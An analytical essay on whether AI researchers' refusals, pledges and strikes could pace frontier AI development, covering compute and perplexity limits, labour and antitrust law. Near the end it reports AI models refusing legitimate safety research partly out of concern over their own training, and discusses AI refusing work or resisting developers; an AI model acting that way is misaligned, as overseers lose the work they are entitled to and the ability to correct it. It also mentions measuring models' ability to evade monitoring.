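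backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and worries that it undermines plans for international agreements based on monitoring compute. Another commenter replied that McCandlish had said "most", so the very largest models may have used more. Even so, an engineer who had promised never to work on a run above 10^26 could have kept the promise and still helped to build some of the leading models of 2026. A company can also train a small model on the output of a large one, and whoever writes the limit has to decide whether to count the compute that went into both.

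Limits based on a model's tested abilities are more closely tied to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some developers name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training make and use a biological weapon. To test for this, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps with and without the model and compare how often they succeed. A microbiologist can judge whether such a test is realistic.

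Capability tests produce results only after a model exists, too late for the people who built it to refuse the work. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict test scores from information such as compute and release date. Such forecasts can give engineers a rough idea of what next year's models will do, but someone deciding whether to quit a particular project needs more certainty. Open Philanthropy also warned in 2025 that the tests themselves were not on track to fill the role that safety rules gave them.

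Hacking ability also tends to come with general programming ability, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. An ability limit is therefore most useful to people with narrow jobs. Someone who builds exercises that train a model to break into computers knows what the exercises teach, but someone who makes the whole model a little better at everything may not think of that as hacking work.

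### Automated research, superintelligence and purpose

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the means to pace "automated AI development". This is a good candidate for work to refuse because it is the process many of them fear most, and refusing it would still allow most uses of AI.

However, automation comes in degrees. A researcher who asks an AI agent to fix a bug in training code has automated a small piece of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its compute. A company could promise to stop when AI does a certain share of the research, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures. But no single task takes the company over the limit, so it is hard to say which task an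 employee should have refused.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The word is easy to campaign on because people can understand why they might not want such a thing without knowing how AI is trained. It is much less useful inside a company, where researchers would approach superintelligence one model at a time. A researcher could promise never to build it and still work on every model until someone announced that superintelligence had been built.

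The remaining way to define dangerous work is by its purpose, which the Biological Weapons Convention uses to separate weapons from vaccines. A purpose test would exclude medical AI and would not go out of date when training methods changed. It works reasonably well for a system that picks targets for drones. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developers mostly intend it to do good. Two researchers could do identical work, one hoping to cure cancer and the other hoping to beat a rival company, and a purpose test would treat them differently because of motives that nobody else could check.

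### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. By November 2026, Altman and Brockman had suggested in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are good enough.

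They needed a way to measure ability. The week before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

During pretraining, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. (In practice it works with fragments of words.) Suppose it gave the three words that came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) converts these into bits by taking the negative logarithm to base 2, which gives 1, 2 and 3. The average is 2 bits, and the perplexity is 2 to the power of that average, or 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model might have given the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for an average of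 about 1.33 bits and a perplexity of about 2.5.

The average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI measured GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7.

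An agreed limit on perplexity would help researchers decide whether to take part in a pretraining run. They can estimate a large run's perplexity from smaller ones, so they would usually know beforehand whether it was likely to cross the limit. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits.

There is no agreed limit yet, and nobody can refuse to exceed one until someone has put a number on it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, dismissed their proposal as a fancy way of having no limits. That judgment is too harsh, because a limit that companies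 can raise only after proving something is still a limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit.

His main objection is that loss covers only pretraining. Models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and receive rewards for doing them well, and much of their ability now comes from that stage. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's calculation of a version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an ability score that combines results from many tests on one scale. The scores below come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the loss figures come from 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

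| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat very easily, by training models in a way that raises the loss without making them less capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real words a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

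Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he found that ability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap left out. OpenAI's history gives some reason for that doubt, because its pretraining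 hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), yet its models became far more capable.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would identify models that loss alone would not. But the first two can be measured only once the model exists, so they would be more useful to a company deciding whether to use a model than to an engineer deciding whether to build it.

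### Safety research can make models more capable

The simpler rule of refusing capability work and doing only safety work is hard to apply because the two overlap. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless, so an engineer who improves the method improves both kinds of training.

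Richard Ren and colleagues tested the overlap between safety and capability in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of several dozen language models a single score for general capability, then checked how closely those scores correlated with results on safety benchmarks. Capability correlated strongly with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on some tests of ethical knowledge. It correlated much less with results on social bias. More capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

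The models in that study are now old, and the pattern may have changed since reasoning models appeared, but the basic problem would remain. If a safety score goes up whenever a model gets stronger, a company can truthfully report progress on safety when it has only built a stronger model. A researcher who joins a "safety" team therefore has to look at what the team does. By this standard, the most useful safety work improves something that would not have improved anyway.

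Recent work on reinforcement learning shows how hard it can be to judge whether AI research is dangerous. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common, so that developers can deal with the causes of bad behaviour. Its contributors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies could probably also use a better understanding of those pressures to train more useful skills. It would be strange to condemn the research for that, but the researchers cannot control which traits other people encourage.

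### The biologists' pledge, rewritten for AI

In 1989 American biologists were promising not to engage "knowingly" in research that would further the development of biological and chemical weapons. An AI researcher could borrow the wording and promise not to engage knowingly in research that will further automated AI research.

The word "knowingly" was the weak point for biologists, because an employer could hide the purpose of their work. AI companies are fairly open about wanting to automate research, so their employees can rarely claim they didn't know. The difficult word for them is "further", as five ordinary jobs show.

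A researcher who works on pretraining efficiency looks for ways to get a better model from the same compute. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks such gains account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Yet the researcher can truthfully say that the same gains help translation and drug design just as much. If "further" includes making every model stronger, the pledge rules out most technical jobs at the company, but if it doesn't, the pledge permits what may be the most important capability work. Two sincere signers could disagree about whether the pledge allows this job, and their colleagues would have no way to settle it.

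Coding environments, the sets of automatically marked programming tasks that models practise on during reinforcement learning, matter a great deal. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, so 18 months of gains came from the later stages of training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the company's pretraining methods and reinforcement learning system as parts of a "hill-climbing machine" for rapid improvement. If the task is to make another AI model train faster, the person who writes it is clearly breaking the pledge. If the task is to repair a shopping website, the answer is less clear, although the model may later use what it learns there in AI research. A company could also mix both kinds of task in one large order and give each engineer only a few.

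Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often to find out whether it is deceiving people. This work would usually be allowed under the pledge, but its findings can still help to build better models. In 2022, researchers designing a new type of language model tested it on a pattern-copying task that came from interpretability work at Anthropic. The interpretability researchers could hardly have foreseen this, so it is fair to excuse them under the word "knowingly" in the pledge. Someone who moved to a team that used such findings to design the next model would not have that excuse.

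Measuring a dangerous ability does not create it, but a developer could train on a test of how well AI can do AI research if it obtained the tasks and the marking scheme, since a training environment consists of the same two things. Under the pledge, an outside tester may run such a test if the tasks stay private, but may not hand them over for training. This case is fairly clear once colleagues know who has access, which a contract can specify.

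Automating safety research is the clearest breach on a literal reading, because it is automated AI research, but many safety researchers want it. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated researcher to work on keeping AI under control, and promised the project a fifth of the compute it had secured so far. An agent that can design and run experiments on deception can probably also run experiments on efficiency. Signers who wanted to continue would need an exception for safety, which would bring back the problem with biodefence, where people doing much the same work can describe it as either protection or preparation for an attack.

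A narrower pledge would be easier to keep. Signers could promise not to write training tasks that consist of AI research, and not to let an agent start a large training run without a person's approval. Colleagues could check the code and the records of each run for breaches, much as a biologist could check an experiment against Colonel Huxsoll's list of steps towards a weapon. But a company could still make its models better at AI research by making pretraining more efficient and training on ordinary coding tasks. Signers could add pretraining efficiency to the pledge, since everyone in a company knows who works on it, but they would then be asking those colleagues to give up their jobs.

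### Is a vague rule good enough?

People often follow vague rules. Nobody can say exactly how much anthrax a vaccine laboratory may keep, but an anthrax bomb plainly breaks the Biological Weapons Convention. Someone could argue that AI researchers likewise need to agree only on the worst cases, and can leave the doubtful ones to individual conscience.

Almost everyone would already object if a company let AI systems design and train their own successors while nobody could follow or stop the process. Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If an employee at one of their companies were asked to switch off the last human checks, they could refuse by quoting their own leaders.

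A rule against fully automating AI development is worth having, but it would probably apply only very late. A germ-weapons programme eventually has to do something a vaccine programme does not, such as filling bombs. An AI company can approach full automation through small changes, letting agents write code under review, then choose some of the experiments, then review each other's work. None of these steps need look much worse than the one before. Executives can also support the rule while insisting that their own company still has enough oversight.

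In 2024 critics accused Anthropic of abandoning an understanding that it would not meaningfully advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Others thought the company's latest model might fit some internal definition of "meaningfully". Neither side could prove its case without an agreed definition.

Vague rules work best when somebody has the job of applying them. Courts decide what counts as reasonable care, and medical boards decide what counts as unprofessional conduct, so doctors can learn from earlier cases. AI researchers have no equivalent. They could create one without government involvement by asking a panel drawn from several companies to publish its opinion on realistic examples, including the five jobs above. The panel's members would disagree about pretraining efficiency, but a researcher asked to write AI research tasks for a model to train on could at least cite a ruling that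 colleagues had seen before the request came.

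## Could refusal by AI researchers restrain capability work without state verification?

An AI researcher considering refusing capability work will soon hear that someone else will do it if they don't. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 paper. Its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), describes a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would be better off without such research, but says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job if he turns it down.

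Glover pointed out that this excuse works for almost any job, including a contract killer's, but he thought anyone who judges an act by its consequences would find it hard to answer. Many people respond by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover did not think this helped, because a fair version of the question has to mention that an equally good scientist is waiting to take the job, which leads to the same answer as before.

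Glover had more hope for the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses can look for useful research that a less scrupulous replacement probably would not have done. Refusing on principle also makes the work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and leaves the scientist free to criticise it without seeming hypocritical. Someone who takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible has to deceive an employer every day, and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. But Glover admitted these effects would not always be enough, for example when an unknown scientist has a large family and no other offers.

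Side effects can also reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover called these spirals and noted that it is often impossible to predict where one will start. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 with an example of 100 people. One will act whatever the others do, a second will act if one other person has, a third needs two others, and so on, so all 100 end up acting. If the second person needs two others instead, only the first acts. A survey would find almost no difference between the two groups, so the size of a petition is a poor guide to how many people would follow a colleague who quit.

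Other people say that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal a villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. He concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who makes a dangerous model very slightly better, but it does not answer an engineer whose replacement would have made the same improvement.

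The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that consequences were not all that mattered. In *Against Utilitarianism*, he describes George, a chemist with small children and poor health who needs work. An older colleague can get him a job in a chemical warfare laboratory. George opposes chemical weapons, but the colleague says that refusing won't make the job go away. If George refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who would push the research harder. Williams argued that it matters to George's integrity whether he is the one who does the work. Glover replied that someone who keeps their hands clean at other people's expense may be self-indulgent.

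*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) agrees with Williams in the case of AI developers, but adds that deciding what not to build is also a collective question, because a company that builds a dubious model puts pressure on others to follow. Williams may be right about George's integrity, but George's refusal does not restrain the laboratory, because it hires another chemist.

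### Are AI researchers really replaceable?

The careers charity 80,000 Hours once gave replaceability a lot of weight and later apologised for oversimplifying it. Its article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) explains that an employer who loses the best candidate for a skilled job may hire someone much worse, or nobody. If a researcher's work appears to do a large amount of harm, the harm is still large even if their true effect is only half of what it appears to be.

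Replacing a researcher who refuses can also leave a vacancy elsewhere. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) described a chain in which the replacement leaves another job, which someone else then fills, and so on. An AI company might hire the replacement from a university or a safety team, which would be hurt more by the loss than the company was by the refusal.

The supply of willing people also affects prices. Christensen notes in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that an extra arms seller may drive prices down, so that an oppressive government can afford more weapons. Similarly, each researcher willing to do capability work makes a team slightly cheaper to hire. This effect is probably small in AI, where companies have shown that they will pay very large sums for the people they most want.

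### How many would have to refuse?

Blocking a project takes far more refusals than slowing it. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people in the world could do a certain kind of frontier research, and a project needs 200 of them. At least 4,801 people, just over 96 per cent, would have to refuse to block the project. If 95 per cent refused, the project could still hire from the remaining 250.

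If research output grows with the square root of labour, doubling the staff raises output by only about 41 per cent, because people duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. Under the same assumption, if a fifth of the staff leave and nobody replaces them, output falls by about 11 per cent, which would add about six weeks to a one-year project.

Refusal has less effect when AI systems do much of the work. If they already do four times as much as the human staff, people contribute one of every five units of labour. Losing a fifth of the staff then reduces total labour from 5 units to 4.8, and output falls to the square root of 4.8/5 of its previous level, a cut of about 2 per cent. The same project would finish about a week late. The table shows the fall in output for larger losses.

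| Share of human staff who leave | No AI labour | AI does 4 times the human labour | AI does 6 times the human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 29% | 5% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | 11% | 7% |

The bottom row shows a problem with the calculation, since no company today could lose its whole research staff and slow down by only a tenth. The calculation assumes that AI labour is a perfect substitute for human labour, but agents still need people to choose their tasks and check the results. If each person can supervise only a fixed number of agents, losing a fifth of the people also idles a fifth of the agents, and the cut is 11 per cent again. The true effect is probably somewhere between 2 and 11 per cent, and it will move towards the lower figure as agents need less supervision.

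The calculation also treats everyone as equally important. Suppose only ten of the 200 know how to rescue a large training run when it fails. If all ten left, the run might stop even though 95 per cent of the staff were still at work. A group this small would be much easier to organise than 4,801 people, but a company would also pay the most to keep its members.

Finally, a shortage of compute may limit the effect of refusal. If a team already has more ideas than it has chips to test them on, losing some members slows it little. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and cap the share that goes to capability research. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself,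 by about a year.

Managers decide how to divide the compute, so employees cannot impose such a cap. They could still refuse to work until the company published audited figures. If compute is the main limit on research, a strike for that purpose might slow research more than the loss of labour alone would.

### How many researchers does a frontier project need?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled much costlier American ones in early 2025, had listed a little over 200 authors on its five main papers by then. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of them had never studied or worked outside China. A few hundred people can therefore be enough to build a competitive model, and a taboo among researchers in San Francisco might never reach them. Other projects are much larger or credit more of their contributors, and Google's report on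 Gemini 2.5 had more than 3,000 authors.

The best AI researchers are fairly concentrated geographically. Using papers from a leading AI conference in 2022, the American think tank MacroPolo estimated that 57 per cent of the top 2 per cent of researchers worked in the United States and 12 per cent in China. China's share may well have grown since. Even if all 1,300 or so signers of the July statement on pacing AI had belonged to the hypothetical 5,000 and refused to work, about 3,700 people would remain for a project that needed 200.

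AI already does much of the capability work. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

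Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew on that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers slowed down substantially. If the forecast is right, researchers may have only a year or so left to use their labour as leverage. After that, a company could dismiss everyone who refused and use AI instead.

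High pay can make refusal harder or easier. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Someone who quits usually gives up the shares they have not yet earned, so a new recruit has a lot to lose. A longtime researcher who has already sold shares may never need another salary, and is much better able to refuse than George was.

### Six weeks without pretraining

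Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

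The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can find better methods and then use them in the delayed run.

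Managers made this decision, but employees who refused to start the same run for six weeks would presumably have caused the same few days of delay. Refusing other tasks could cause a longer delay. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it. Lifland expects that keeping up this wait as progress accelerates would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

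Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is nearly as good. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. All these estimates depend on one model of how AI progress accelerates, which nobody has yet been able to test against the events it describes.

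Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a pause is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on how whistleblowers are treated.

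### The law on reporting danger

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

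California has since filled part of this gap with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers to punish certain employees who tell their managers or the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

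SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher who noticed such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations. But SB 53 also makes voluntary promises partly enforceable, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company commits in its framework to pausing under certain conditions and then doesn't, an employee who reports this is reporting a violation, and the state can fine the company.

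Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers nationwide, including those who report a substantial danger to public safety that breaks no law. Workers who won their case could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay.

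None of these measures does much for someone who refuses. California protects an employee who will not take part in an illegal activity, but training a more capable model is usually legal. American employers can generally fire people for any reason that the law does not forbid. Legislators could change this, as Congress did in 1973 for some doctors and nurses who refuse on moral grounds to take part in abortions. A similar law for AI would need to define the work that researchers may refuse in terms a court could apply. For now, the law gives more protection to people who expose work than to those who refuse to do it, and exposure also achieved more than refusal in the secret weapons programmes.

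### May researchers agree to stop together?

Companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from restricting output together. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Public statements of opinion are weak evidence of an agreement, but the lawsuit gives company lawyers another reason to worry about a joint pause.

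Good intentions do not reliably protect an ethics code from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that it could not justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A code in which AI companies agreed not to compete on capability could face the same objection.

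Employees face less antitrust risk. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labour is not an article of commerce, and courts have generally exempted workers who act together in their own interest from antitrust law. They can lose this protection if they combine with businesses to limit competition, so engineers from several companies who agreed to refuse certain work would be safer if their chief executives took no part. Several executives signed the July statement, but it carried less risk because the signatories were asking the government to act, which antitrust law allows people to do together.

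American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and Belfield credits them with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff. The law less clearly covers protests about what a product might do to the public. In 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The workers complained to the federal labour board, but they had to argue that their protest was about their own working conditions.

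Several other rules make a strike over capability work risky:

- The law does not protect supervisors and managers, and many of the researchers whom a company could least replace lead teams.
- Employees who keep working but refuse some of their tasks usually have less protection than employees who stop work completely.
- A company may permanently replace people who strike for ordinary economic reasons.

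British law also restricts strikes, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It mainly protects strikes over issues such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work, and workers must act through a union that has held a ballot.

In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle cargo going to or from the Soviet Union because it had invaded Afghanistan. Two years later the US Supreme Court ruled that, under federal law, judges could not order them back to work just because their motive was political. In a separate case, it held that the boycott was illegal because it hurt American businesses that had no part in the dispute. The second ruling would probably not apply to AI researchers who refused their own employer's work, because their dispute would be with that employer.

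Researchers could lower the risk of being the first to refuse by signing a conditional pledge, under which each person refuses only once enough colleagues have promised to do the same. The organisers could set the threshold for a particular team, such as two-thirds of the people who run large training jobs. Nobody would lose their job for stopping work before the threshold was met, though managers might still punish people for signing.

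### What if the AI systems refused?

The AI systems that do a growing share of the research could in principle refuse to do it too. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. The constitution compares Claude to one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, such as the soldiers who would have to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks.

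Claude may also decline other work it finds seriously unethical, as a conscientious objector would, but Anthropic says it should object openly and not lie, secretly do bad work or resist retraining. For now, Claude should also practically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Anthropic does not yet trust its judgement enough. The constitution does not treat ordinary capability research as something to refuse, and Claude does a lot of it.

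If AI systems refused, a company could not easily replace them with other copies of the same model, because copies share the same training and would tend to refuse the same things. In the example where AI does four times the human labour, losing all the AI labour would cut output by 55 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if a fifth of the people left. One participant in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how people understand AI, supported letting AI refuse, arguing that an AI built as a mere tool, unable to do so, would let ill-intentioned people do enormous harm.

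However, the company decides what its models refuse, and it can train them to stop refusing or switch to another model. People have repeatedly shown that a little extra training removes most refusals from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A refusal that the developer intended is therefore self-restraint by the company, and it lasts only as long as the managers want. If they changed their minds, engineers would have to do the retraining, which would give the engineers a clear task to refuse.

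A refusal that the developer did not intend would be alarming. Researchers would struggle to tell whether the model was acting on principle or protecting its own goals, and AI that resists its developers is one of the dangers that make people want to slow down. A model might also refuse work that should continue, such as safety research. The UK AI Security Institute found in tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with such research, partly out of concern about involvement in their own training.

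### Would refusal hand the work to the least careful?

If only conscientious people refuse, the people who remain will care less about safety on average. George's keener rival is the simplest example, and a careful company could likewise lose its place to a less careful one. Suppose, as another reader suggested under StanislavKrym's post, that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if a careful company develops the most powerful AI and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. If the two are equally likely to develop it first, the overall chance is 70 per cent. If the careful company stops, the chance falls to 60 per cent, because the rival is then sure to win.

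Stopping would then make sense only if it raised the rival's chance of success above 70 per cent. It might, because a company with no close competitors can take its time. But refusals that weaken one of several close competitors could make matters worse. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) identifies falling behind in a race as a cause of unsafe development, and a company that has lost staff may take less care over safety to catch up.

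According to a summary from Fudan University, a proposal for a joint pause acknowledges that one laboratory would achieve much less by stopping alone. It would fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. The proposal therefore calls for well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification.

China is the usual example of a rival that would carry on. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers would have less valuable secrets to steal and weaker American models to learn from by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This is persuasive while Chinese companies are behind, but it would stop being true if they caught up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country has an urgent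 reason to race only if its rivals are racing too, so people should first check whether those rivals are racing.

Refusal could still be a useful first step towards verified rules. Amodei believes that recruits already influence AI companies by turning down offers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious interest in this story, since it makes joining Anthropic look like a way to improve its rivals. But a candidate with several offers can easily try it.

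The July statement has had some influence on policy proposals. IFP, an American policy institute, took it up in recommendations to the US government, including one to use talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated AI research. A strike would attract more attention than a statement and might persuade politicians that people inside the companies meant what they said. But it might also persuade them that a few highly paid engineers were holding back technology the public wanted.

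Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. A pause by American researchers might send a similar signal, but Chinese officials might not believe it, just as Soviet officials did not believe the United States had given up germ weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make verification a key part of their proposed agreement because the United States and China don't trust each other.

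Some checking is possible without a government. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. If several companies did this, researchers at one could learn whether another had stopped work, and would have less reason to fear that their refusal had only helped a competitor. Employees could make such access a condition of working on the next model. Amodei already supports this modest demand, and managers elsewhere would find it much harder to reject than a permanent halt. But evaluators inside American companies could not check whether Chinese laboratories had stopped.
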